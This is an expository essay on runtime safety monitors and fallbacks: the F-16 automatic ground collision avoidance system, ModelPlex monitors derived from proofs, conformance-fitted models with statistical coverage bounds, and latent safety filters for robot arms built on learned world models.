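Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system must go inactive. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks preventing nuisances, its term for false alarms, above recovering the aircraft. This order is strange for a life-saving device, and it came from experience with earlier systems.

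The F-16 had carried six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, decide and pull up, so a competent pilot flying low on purpose gets many warnings about ground they were going to avoid anyway. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off. The warnings were also useless to pilots who had blacked out. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that found these blackouts last 28 seconds in total.

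More people can die because pilots switch a monitor off than because it triggers late. A monitor that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only 59% if pilots had it switched off on 40% of the flights that needed it. A less sensitive monitor that pilots left on would do much better if it prevented 85%.

An automatic recovery can start later than a warning because it needs no allowance for human reactions. When Burns's team had pilots fly at the ground from many angles, they pulled up with about 1.5 s to spare. The team set Auto GCAS to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 s of available reaction time, when an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. (Burns describes the 1.5 s as time from impact, but it probably means time left to start a recovery. In the 30° dive above, an F-16 literally 1.5 s from the ground would be 188 m up and need 210 m.)

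This margin is feasible because the errors, converted into time, fit between the last moment when a crash can be avoided and the point where pilots act themselves. That depends heavily on accurate terrain data. If the data were wrong by 100 m instead of 10 m, the margin in the example would have to be 1.1 s in the 30° dive and 2.5 s in the 10° dive. The system would then either interrupt ordinary low flying or fail to prevent some crashes.

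Altunkaya and Özkol give the formal condition for a nuisance-free recovery:

min over t of |h_aircraft(t) − h_terrain(t)| = h_buffer

Under this equation, the aircraft's closest approach to the terrain equals the buffer. The system acted too early if the aircraft stays farther away than that, and too late if it comes closer. At least one control input must also stay at its permitted limit until the closest approach. Otherwise a system could satisfy the equation by starting early and pulling up gently, and the pilot would consider the takeover unnecessary.

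No real recovery satisfies the equation exactly, because the model is always slightly wrong. An aircraft that climbs better than predicted stays above the buffer, which means the takeover came slightly earlier than necessary, while one that climbs worse uses up some of the buffer. Altunkaya and Özkol's own design replaces the predicted path with a constraint on the aircraft's current state. It avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives, but simulation cannot show how well it would work on a real aircraft that behaves differently from the model.

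### Flight tests

The earliest version, from the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured only the height above the ground directly below and so could not detect a mountain ahead. A larger buffer would not have fixed this, and in 1992 engineers replaced the altimeter with the terrain map. According to Skoog, one test F-16 made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of research to avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft, and in 1995 the technology saved the test aircraft.

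The 1998 tests exposed a weakness in the fallback. If the pilot pushed the controls the wrong way for just 0.3 s during a recovery, the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet, far more than a 50 ft buffer would cover. The team stopped pilots from rolling or yawing during a recovery, but let them pull harder or switch the system off.

The last research phase ended in 2010 with its 103rd flight (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing*, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine counts about 1,600 automatic recoveries, while Fabara counts more than 2,000. Under Skoog's plan for runs over smooth terrain, the team simulated every run before flying it. Crews began with at least 4 s of available reaction time and worked down to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 s, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable. These runs therefore left two to six times as much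 time to react as the operational system does, and evidence about the final second had to come largely from simulations checked against the flights.

Griffin and colleagues concluded that the system would have prevented every past F-16 crash of this kind with the landing gear up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of such fatalities. Both claims come from organizations that developed the system.

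Heavy aircraft need a different fallback because they cannot pull up as hard as a fighter. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested software that predicts three or five escape paths, including turns to the left and right. The software takes over a time margin before the point at which every path would hit the terrain, then flies the path with the longest time until collision. Having several paths reduces false alarms because one blocked path no longer forces a takeover.

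The team flew the software on a Learjet against simulated terrain. Trombetta concluded that three escape paths could be enough if all of them climbed. The recommendations addressed shortfalls in prediction. The aircraft needed more precise control of its climb angle, and the software needed entry settings that fit the aircraft's current state. Trombetta also wanted the software to keep checking the terrain during the escape, to catch cases where the aircraft drifts from its intended path.

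### The record in service

An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the figures as 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division cited the higher figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory's figures may be lower only because its page is older.

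These saves are more convincing than most counts of accidents avoided because the system acts so late, with less than a second left to start a pull-up. In one case, a student pilot blacked out in a high-speed maneuver and regained consciousness during the recovery. Without the system, the pilot would almost certainly have died.

The counts cannot give a success rate because they do not include needless takeovers, flights with the system inactive, or crashes that it failed to prevent. Even a perfect record of 12 recoveries in 12 emergencies would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%, so it could not confirm the laboratory's 98%. A comparison with the 34 earlier crashes would also have to allow for changes in fleet size and hours flown. Some problems appeared only in service, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's test squadron was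 still testing fixes for them after installation began.

### Hazards outside the model

Whitcomb and colleagues define these crashes to include collisions with trees and man-made obstacles. The terrain map is a grid of ground heights, so a new radio mast or a power line can be missing from the profile, and the predicted recovery may pass through it. Raising the buffer to 100 m to cover masts would make low-level flight impossible, including flight like that in the 1998 demonstration, where the pilot flew at about 200 ft (61 m) and climbed over power lines by sight. Adding the obstacles to the map would be better.

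The map also omits other aircraft, so a pull-up that avoids the ground could cause a midair collision. The laboratory developed a separate system to prevent these collisions, in which aircraft exchange data and choose among nine maneuvers, and then began work on combining the two systems. Protection is also missing during landing. The 1998 prototype went into standby whenever the landing gear was down, because an aircraft on final approach has to descend to the ground.

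The buffer can cover a small navigation error but not a failed navigation system. Auto GCAS therefore has integrity monitors that check whether its components are working well enough for a safe automatic recovery. If they are not, the system stays inactive and the pilot flies without its protection. This default is tolerable because pilots are nearly always flying safely when this happens.

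## Monitors that check whether the model still fits

The integrity monitors in Auto GCAS check its components, but a monitor can also check the model by comparing each prediction with what then happens. If the two differ by more than the error engineers allowed for, the safety argument no longer applies and a fallback takes over. Whether the fallback helps depends mostly on how early the disagreement appears.

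### Deriving a monitor from a proof

ModelPlex, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University, derives the comparison from a mathematical proof. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes the steps. Engineers model the decisions the controller may take and the physics that follows, then use a theorem prover to show that the model never reaches the failure set. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and stays true after every step of the model. From the same model, the software derives an arithmetic formula that is true for exactly the pairs of consecutive states the model could produce. The slow work is done in advance, so at runtime the monitor only has to put the previous and current readings into the formula. If the result is false, it switches to the fallback.

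Mitsch and Platzer give a very small example. At each step a program may either add 1 to *a* and leave *b* alone, or leave *a* alone and set *b* to any value up to 3. Writing a⁺ and b⁺ for the next values, the formula is

(a⁺ = a + 1 and b⁺ = b) or (a⁺ = a and b⁺ ≤ 3)

A step from a = 2 and b = 3 to a = 3 and b = 3 passes, but a step from the same start to a = 2 and b = 4 fails, whatever caused the step.

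Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, applied the method to a robot whose controller makes a decision at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, at rate *b*. To do anything else while moving, such as accelerating at up to *A*, it needs the nearest stationary obstacle to be further away than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

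The first term is the ordinary stopping distance. The second covers one control cycle, during which the robot might accelerate before the controller can react. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s can cover 0.21 m in one cycle and reach 2.2 m/s. It then needs 1.21 m to stop, so the required distance is 1.42 m.

If obstacles may move at up to 1 m/s, the distance rises to 2.62 m. (This follows from the paper's formula. Its table of distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones.) The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens, so a forklift can still drive into it.

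Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow for error. Uncertainty about the robot's position adds directly to the distance the robot must keep from an obstacle. If the brakes may deliver as little as 70% of what the controller commands, a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1.94 m from a stationary obstacle, which would keep it safe on the wet floor.

### Errors caught before and after they act

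Suppose the controller issues a command to accelerate with 1.3 m clear. The formula evaluates to false before the command reaches the motors, and the monitor sends a braking command instead. The proof still applies to the robot because the robot has not carried out the command to accelerate.

An error in the model's physics shows up only in later readings. ModelPlex has a theorem for this case too, but it assumes that the fallback starts from the last state before the violation. In a physical system, as Mitsch and Platzer put it, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else", so a real fallback starts at least one reading later, in a state that the proof may not cover.

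The wet floor example shows how this can lead to a collision. The robot is moving at 2 m/s with 1.45 m clear ahead, and the monitor, using the original model that assumes full braking, lets it coast. One cycle later, 1.25 m remain and the monitor orders the robot to brake. The model predicts a speed of 1.80 m/s after the next 0.1 s, but the measured speed is 1.86 m/s, so the monitor correctly reports that the model is wrong. By then the robot needs 1.24 m to stop and has only 1.06 m. The fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing, and it hits the obstacle at 0.7 m/s. A short brake test in open space would have exposed the same error while the robot still had room to stop.

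A comparison made after the action is even less useful for the agent that deletes a storage volume, because it would reveal the missing backup only once the data were gone.

### Widening the model until it contains the records

ModelPlex takes bounds such as the 70% as given. Other methods obtain them from recordings. A model that includes a set of possible disturbances predicts a set of outcomes for each time step, called the reachable set. The model is reachset-conformant if these sets contain everything the real system could do at each step. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) fit such models by adjusting the disturbance set so that the predicted sets are as small as possible while still containing all recorded measurements.

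The nominal model of the braking robot predicts that speed falls by 0.20 m/s every 0.1 s. Suppose that recordings on dry floors show reductions between 0.17 and 0.22 m/s. A disturbance of ±0.03 m/s covers them all. It allows for braking as weak as 1.7 m/s², which raises the worst predicted stopping distance from 2 m/s from 1.0 m to 1.18 m. A single wet-floor recording with a reduction of 0.14 m/s would double the disturbance and raise the distance to 1.43 m. The method produces a margin of the right size, provided that someone has recorded the robot on a wet floor.

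If none of a conformant model's predicted outcomes is in the failure set, the real system cannot reach that set either. Properties that concern the order of events need a stricter match between the model and the system. Suppose a modeled robot starts on the left or right of a corridor's center line and stays on that side, while the real robot sometimes changes sides. At any moment, each robot could be on either side, so the reachable sets agree. A proof that the modeled robot never touches a wall therefore holds for the real robot, but a proof that it never crosses the center line does not.

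To transfer that second property, the model must be able to reproduce every complete path of measurements, which is called trace conformance. Simulation conformance also requires the internal states to match, so engineers have to be able to measure them. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, fit models of all three kinds with the same procedure. For a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, the reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the unseen paths. The trace-conformant ones reproduced 97% or more, with predicted sets of almost the same size. Simulation conformance required larger sets, 1.67 times as large for the quadrotor.

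### What a finite number of tests can show

Conformance is a claim about every situation and every possible outcome, and a finite set of recordings always leaves some untested. Lützow and Althoff accordingly note that engineers can check it on samples but not prove it in general. They can, however, bound the probability that the next recording falls outside the predictions. Suppose the procedure fits *d* disturbance sizes to *n* recordings, and the recordings and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The next case then stays inside the predicted sets with an average probability of at least

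1 − d/(n + 1)

This is because there are at most *d* recordings whose removal would change the fitted sizes. A new case can break the bounds only if it would have been one of these if included in the fit, and each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be one.

For the pendulum, which has five sizes to fit, Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 recordings guarantee 95% coverage with near certainty, and that 98% coverage takes about 1,160. The bounds held in their simulations. On measurements from a KUKA industrial robot, the fitted models covered about 98% of unseen recordings. Each recording lasted only half a second, though, so a monitor would check 7,200 such windows in an hour of operation, and at a 2% rate about 144 of them would leave the predicted set. The guarantee also applies to filtered signals, so it does not cover effects fast enough to be filtered out.

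A test on a car's brake system shows how weak the guarantee is when data are scarce. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) fitted six disturbance sizes to six recordings, which included wet and corroded brakes. The predictions then contained two recordings that the fit had not used, but with six sizes and six recordings the formula guarantees only a 14% chance of containing a new one. Reaching 95% would take 119 recordings. The researchers acknowledge that useful guarantees need many more tests, and more varied ones, since every recording used the same pressure command.

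Their main theoretical result is that models remain conformant when engineers connect components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. One team can fit a model of the hydraulic unit and another a model of the friction between pad and disk, and the combined model is conformant if both parts are. With three components in five variants each, engineers need 15 component studies instead of 125 studies of complete systems. The combined model usually predicts a wider range than a model fitted to the whole system, as it did for braking torque in the brake example, because each part adds its own allowance for error.

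The statistical guarantee also carries over to the combined model, but the formula must count the fitted sizes of all components together. The two brake components have 21 in total, fitted to eight recordings, and the formula gives no guarantee for those numbers. Each component's tests must also resemble the conditions it will face once connected, which a test bench may not reproduce.

### A recovery plan that stays available

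An alarm is useful only if a safe action is still possible when it sounds. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The network had learned from images of clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, rain started after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

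Their remedy, fallback-safe predictive control, makes two plans at every step. One pursues the task using the camera's estimates and tightens the constraints to allow for their normal error. The other, the fallback, must work without the camera, using only the sensors that remain reliable, and end in a recovery set. This is a set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely without the lost information, such as a drone standing in an empty field. The controller adjusts its normal actions so that a fallback plan always exists, and switches to that plan when the alarm sounds.

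Auto GCAS also acts while its fallback still works, but its pull-up relies on the same navigation data as the prediction. Planning for the loss of a sensor restricts normal operation more. Suppose a drone that loses its camera strays by up to 10% of the distance it then flies, and each available landing field has a radius of 5 m. The drone can safely reach a field from at most 50 m away, so its whole route has to stay within 50 m of a field, even if that means a detour.

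The alarm uses a score for how unusual the camera's input looks. To set the threshold, engineers run trials in the new conditions and apply conformal calibration, which uses past cases to choose a threshold so that the chance of a new case violating it is at most a stated level. In the simplest version, they take 19 trials in which the estimates failed and set the threshold at the lowest score recorded at a failure. If the next failure is exchangeable with those 19, the chance that the alarm misses it is at most 1 in 20. Sinha and colleagues use a version that covers repeated checks throughout a run.

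This guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the threshold then ends up so low that the alarm sounds nearly all the time, causing many false alarms. In the taxiing simulations, the false-alarm rate was low, and calibration needed far fewer samples than training the network did. But the trials must contain the kinds of failures that will occur later, so someone has to anticipate conditions such as rain and include them. The method also assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate.

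### Alarms based on prediction error

A learned model can serve as its own monitor by predicting the next reading and raising an alarm if the actual reading is too far off. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a small neural network to predict its pressure from past pressures and commands. They fitted bounds that contained all the recorded errors. The network needed wider bounds than a physics-based model, so an alarm built on it would be less sensitive.

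Sudden changes are the easier case. When the researchers doubled the gain of the pressure controller, the measurements left the range predicted by the old physics-based model between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the braking. A runtime alarm based on that range would have sounded after about 0.2 s, when a car at 100 km/h has traveled more than 5 m. The pressure had built up faster than predicted, so the alarm would have revealed a wrong model without any sign of danger. Refitting the model with the new recording widened the range enough to contain it. Until such a recording exists, engineers can only widen the range by judgment, and no statistical guarantee applies.

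Slow changes are harder to detect. Mitsch and Platzer consider an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed with a sensor error of up to 0.1. In the model, that speed is constant at 0.5 in their units. Two readings within that error can differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings has to accept any difference up to that size. In their example, the speed drifts for two steps without an alarm, and the monitor reacts only when a single step exceeds 0.2. If every step stayed below that, it would never react. Over ten steps, the monitor's formula allows a total deviation of 2.2, more than four times the speed.

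The improved monitor stores the range of speeds that fits all readings so far. If the readings drift upward by 0.05 per step, with no other error, this range becomes empty at the fifth step and the alarm sounds. The monitor still misses a total drift of less than 0.2. In simulations of a water tank with a noisy sensor, 6% of the steps that the monitor passed were violations, and it raised false alarms on about 7% of the normal steps. With perfect sensors it made no errors.

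Remembering the range works well here because the true speed is constant. When the model allows some real change at every step, drift within that allowance can go undetected indefinitely. Suppose the robot's model allows 1 cm of unexplained movement per 0.1 s step. A position reading that drifts by just under 1 cm per step passes every check and uses up a half-meter margin in about five seconds.

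Adding up the errors helps if the normal ones are random and average out to zero. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. After *n* steps their sum has a standard deviation of √n cm, while a steady drift of *d* cm per step has contributed *nd*. If the alarm sounds at four standard deviations, it typically takes 16/d² steps:

| Drift per step | Typical time to alarm | Position error by then |
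|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1.6 s | 16 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 6.4 s | 32 cm |
| 0.2 cm | 40 s | 80 cm |
| 0.1 cm | 160 s | 160 cm |

Slower drift builds up a larger error before the alarm goes off. If the drift is slower than about 0.3 cm per step, the error uses up a half-meter margin before the alarm. Lowering the threshold from four standard deviations to two cuts these errors to a quarter, but it raises the chance of a false alarm at each check from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 44. An independent reference, such as a marker at a known position on the warehouse floor, would help more than any choice of threshold.

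### Why past agreement is weak evidence

All of these monitors compare the model with past events, so they test only the parts of the model that those events depended on. A robot can drive at a constant speed for an hour and match its model perfectly, but that match is not evidence that the model predicts braking correctly, and the robot's next decision may depend on braking.

Conditions can also change between the last check and the next action. The taxiing aircraft had 20 seconds of good position estimates before the rain. A passing ModelPlex check shows that the last step fitted the model and the current state satisfies the invariant. The next step is safe if the world keeps behaving like the model, but the check cannot establish that in advance. Lützow and colleagues state the same limit for their coverage bounds, which do not hold if operating conditions change.

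When a single error is irreversible, even a long record of agreement leaves considerable risk. Suppose an agent has deleted 300 storage volumes, and each time a later check found the backup that the records listed. At 95% confidence, the records could still be wrong for up to 1% of volumes. That bound holds only if the next volume resembles the first 300, which is doubtful if the agent began with temporary files and has now reached the customer database.

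## Robot safety filters built on learned world models

Nobody has a practical equation for when a vase topples or a tomato rolls out of a dustpan. To prevent such failures, engineers now train a neural network world model on recorded camera images and actions, then build the safety filter on top of it. The filter still needs a margin, but its state no longer consists of quantities measured in units such as meters and seconds, and the learned model's error usually has no known bound.

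### How the filter decides

A safety filter built on a learned world model, called a latent safety filter, has three learned parts. An encoder compresses the current images into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. A value function V scores each latent state by how unsafe the worst future moment would be if the robot acted as safely as possible from then on.

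To train V, engineers label recorded moments as safe or failed and fit a classifier l(z) that is negative for failures. Leaving out a discount factor that helps training, V then satisfies

V(z) = min( l(z), max over actions of V(next z) )

Suppose an arm is reaching past a vase that is still upright, with l = 0.8. If the best available action leads to a state with V = 0.3, then V is 0.3 now, because the arm will come closer to an accident but can avoid one. If the arm is moving so fast that even the best action leads to a state with V = −0.2, then V is −0.2 now, although the vase hasn't fallen yet.

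At each step, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce and evaluates V there. If V is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback, which is the action with the highest V.

Learning V by trial and error on a real robot would cause many real failures, so the training runs inside the world model. V and the fallback therefore inherit the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car and a world model whose training data did not cover driving into one of the forbidden regions. When the model simulates the car entering that region, the car jumps to a safe spot elsewhere. A value function trained on such futures will rate the region as safe.

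### Setting a threshold from recorded hazards

Conformal calibration, the method that set the alarm for the taxiing aircraft, can also set the threshold that any filter of this kind needs. Engineers collect n actions that led to failure, called hazards, and keep them out of the training data. The filter gives each hazard a danger score and will refuse any action that scores at or above the threshold.

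As with the aircraft's alarm, setting the threshold at the lowest of the n scores limits the chance of missing the next hazard to 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 exchangeable hazards is equally likely to score lowest. Setting it at the k-th lowest score raises this limit to k/(n + 1).

A miss rate of δ therefore requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, which is 49 for 2% and 999 for 0.1%. A better filter does not reduce these numbers. Recording 999 failures in simulation takes computing time, but recording them on hardware means breaking 999 vases.

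The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of hazards engineers might have collected. With 49 independent hazards, there is a 14% chance that their threshold misses more than 4% of hazards instead of 2%. With about 600 hazards and the threshold at the 11th lowest score, that chance is well below 1%.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, is designed to detect situations that the world model has not learned. It uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same recordings to predict the next latent state, but started from different random weights. The networks' predictions become similar where there are plenty of recordings, but may differ elsewhere because the data doesn't constrain them.

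Each network predicts a range of outcomes. UNISafe measures the networks' disagreement by taking the spread of all their predictions pooled together and subtracting the average spread of the individual ones. If every network predicts the same wide range, the disagreement is zero, because they all predict a random outcome. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, the disagreement is large. UNISafe adds any situation where disagreement exceeds a threshold to the failure set and trains V on this larger set, so the fallback also learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations.

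Seo and colleagues calibrate this threshold on ordinary recordings, because engineers have no recordings of situations the robot has never met. They set it high enough that disagreement rarely exceeds it in familiar conditions. This limits false alarms but gives no bound on misses. In one test with a simulated car, the calibrated filter detected 95% of unsafe states, and raising the threshold by 0.3 cut that to 43%.

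In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with a latent filter that covered only the recorded kinds of failure, and in 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. A version of UNISafe that did not subtract the individual spreads failed in 18% of runs but left 28% unfinished.

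The weakness of relying on disagreement between networks is that they can agree and still be wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the type of world model that many latent filters use, with ensembles of five networks on four simulated control tasks. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead and compared its predictions with a simulator running the same actions. From unfamiliar starting points, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starting points, while the error in predicted body positions kept growing.

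Their explanation is that the imagined path drifts toward situations that were common in training, where the networks agree, while the real robot is somewhere else. Berger and colleagues show this drift in plots of a few paths, which they present as observations, not proof. The model also overestimated rewards, apparently because the common training situations were mostly successful. Overestimation is dangerous for a safety filter because V also depends on imagined futures.

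UNISafe is partly protected against this drift because V keeps the worst moment along a path. An early spike in disagreement therefore counts even if the networks agree again later. This protection fails if the networks all make the same mistake from the first step, since their disagreement then never spikes.

### Whether the value estimate holds up

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes another filter, ACoFi, which needs no ensemble. ACoFi compares the value it assigned to an action beforehand with a fresh estimate made after the next image arrives. If the first was 0.6 and the second is 0.4, the filter overestimated the value by 0.2. ACoFi records these drops and adds a high quantile of them to its threshold. If drops of 0.2 are common, a proposed action has to score about 0.2 higher than usual.

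A test of ACoFi used a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles in runs of 1,000 steps. With a fixed threshold, the car spent 140 steps per run in states that V rated unsafe. With ACoFi, it spent between 20 and 54, depending on the setting. Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached per run from 5.9 to about one.

These counts, however, are based on V rather than on actual collisions. The formal guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, has the same limit because it bounds how often the learned value turns out lower than predicted. Even if V is wrong about the world, its estimates before and after an action can agree perfectly.

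### Observed prediction error

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal) bases the margin on the world model's measured prediction errors. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent distances to set a radius, then searches all latent states within that radius of the model's next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds.

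This filter intervenes when the states within the radius include unsafe ones, whereas a plain mismatch alarm intervenes whenever the model is wrong. If the arm is far from the vase, V is high everywhere within the radius and the robot carries on. When the arm is near the vase, the same mismatch puts states where the vase falls within the radius, and the fallback takes over. The search roughly doubles the computing time, to 40 ms per step, which is still fast enough for a robot making 15 decisions a second.

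Cao and Bansal compared the three signals on a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 recordings at normal speed. They added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because by each new estimate the car was getting safer, and the car using it also crashed. The observed prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough for the fallback to steer it away.

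### A radius that adjusts itself

The radius comes from a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data that change over time. The designer chooses a target α, the share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius. The method keeps a working value, α(t), and updates it after every step:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err)

Here err is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The next radius is the 1 − α(t+1) quantile of past errors.

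Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each error beyond the radius lowers the working value by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each error within the radius raises the working value by 0.01. These changes cancel out when the error exceeds the radius on one step in five. Starting from 0.2, five consecutive errors beyond the radius bring the working value to zero, and the method then requires an infinite radius.

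This rule comes with a guarantee that does not require exchangeability. Over T steps, the working value changes by λ times the difference between αT and the number of steps that exceeded the radius. It can never go below −λ or above 1 + λ, because the radius becomes infinite at one end and nothing fits inside it at the other. The share of steps that exceed the radius can therefore differ from α by at most

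(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

With these settings, the bound after T steps is 17/T, which is 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000. Up to 37% of the first 100 steps may exceed the radius, and up to about 22% of the first 1,000. During the first 21 steps, or 1.4 seconds at 15 decisions per second, the bound allows every step to exceed the radius.

An infinite radius would make the robot stop permanently, and a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius, using ordinary conformal calibration on whole recordings, but the cap weakens the guarantee. For their real robot, they had 30 calibration recordings and chose loose settings. The combined guarantee is that, with at least 75% probability, no more than 62% of the first 100 steps exceed the radius. This holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration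 recordings.

### The arm and the tomato

Cao and Bansal also tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. When they made the model worse by giving it old images or changing the length of its time steps, their filter had the most successes, but UNISafe had the fewest failures.

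UNISafe achieved this largely by stalling. Its networks disagreed so often in this more complex task that it kept handing control to the fallback, and many runs ended with the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal argue that stalling is the lesser harm because a robot can resume an unfinished task but can't undo toppling a vase. By that standard, UNISafe is arguably the better filter where failures are serious enough.

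A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The researchers replayed recordings of 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and a latent filter without a margin prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. With images ten steps old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

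Each of these comparisons used 20 replays. A replay also continues with its recorded actions whatever happens, so UNISafe could not get stuck as it had in the simulation.

### What the long-run average leaves out

Suppose a robot arm takes 1,000 steps and passes close to a vase during 50 of them. A rule that allows the error to exceed the radius on 20% of steps permits 200 such steps, and all 50 near the vase could be among them. This is plausible because contact between objects is hard to predict. In the tomato experiment, prediction error spiked when the tomato bounced around in the pan.

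The guarantee would hold even for a rule that ignored the data and used an infinite radius on four steps out of five and a radius of zero on the fifth. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, where it kept coverage near its 90% target while a fixed rule failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. An average over two years is a sensible measure for a forecaster, but if a robot breaks a vase, predicting the next hundred steps correctly does not undo the damage.

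The second gap is that V still assumes the old dynamics. The braking robot on the wet floor measured 1.86 m/s where its model had predicted 1.80. A filter that widens the state by that error would consider speeds up to 1.92 m/s, which raises the dry-floor model's predicted stopping distance from 0.86 m to 0.92 m, but the robot needs 1.24 m. The wider set covers the error already made, but the model will repeat that error at every later step. In a learned filter, the radius may happen to be large enough to make up for this, and in the experiments it often was. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

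### When intervening changes the data

Ordinary conformal calibration depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and a filter can break this condition by acting on its threshold. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how this happens when a robot drives around people or other vehicles. Engineers record the robot driving without a margin and calculate the margin it needs. Once the robot uses that margin, the people and vehicles around it react to its new behavior, and the recordings no longer represent how they act.

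If a robot starts to keep half a meter from pedestrians, they may begin to step into the gap. A margin calculated from new recordings would be different, and using it would change the pedestrians' behavior again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and updates the robot's policy in rounds, with a calibration that allows for the shift each update causes. *Who Moved My Distribution?* looks for a margin that remains valid for the behavior it causes.

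The problem can arise even when the robot is alone, because when the fallback pulls an arm back from a vase, the robot enters a sequence of states that its calibration recordings may not contain. Cao and Bansal name this as a limitation of their cap on the radius. The adaptive rule itself avoids the problem, but only because its guarantee covers only an average.

### Two margins for a latent state

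A better threshold or a better measure of error could address the problems described so far. Some failures would remain even with both, because the latent state lacks the relevant information.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out when a proof about the latent model also holds for the real system. They use a barrier function, a number computed from the latent state that is positive where the filter considers the system safe. On the latent model, the controller never lets the barrier fall faster than r times its current value, so it can approach zero but not cross it. The real system's latent state may move differently from the model by up to γ per second. If the barrier changes by at most s per unit of latent distance, this mismatch can lower it by an extra sγ per second. The barrier then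 stays above

−sγ/r

The filter therefore needs a margin of sγ/r. Like the margins in robust control, it is proportional to the bound on the model's error. But the proof also requires that no unsafe state share a latent state with anything inside the region the filter certifies.

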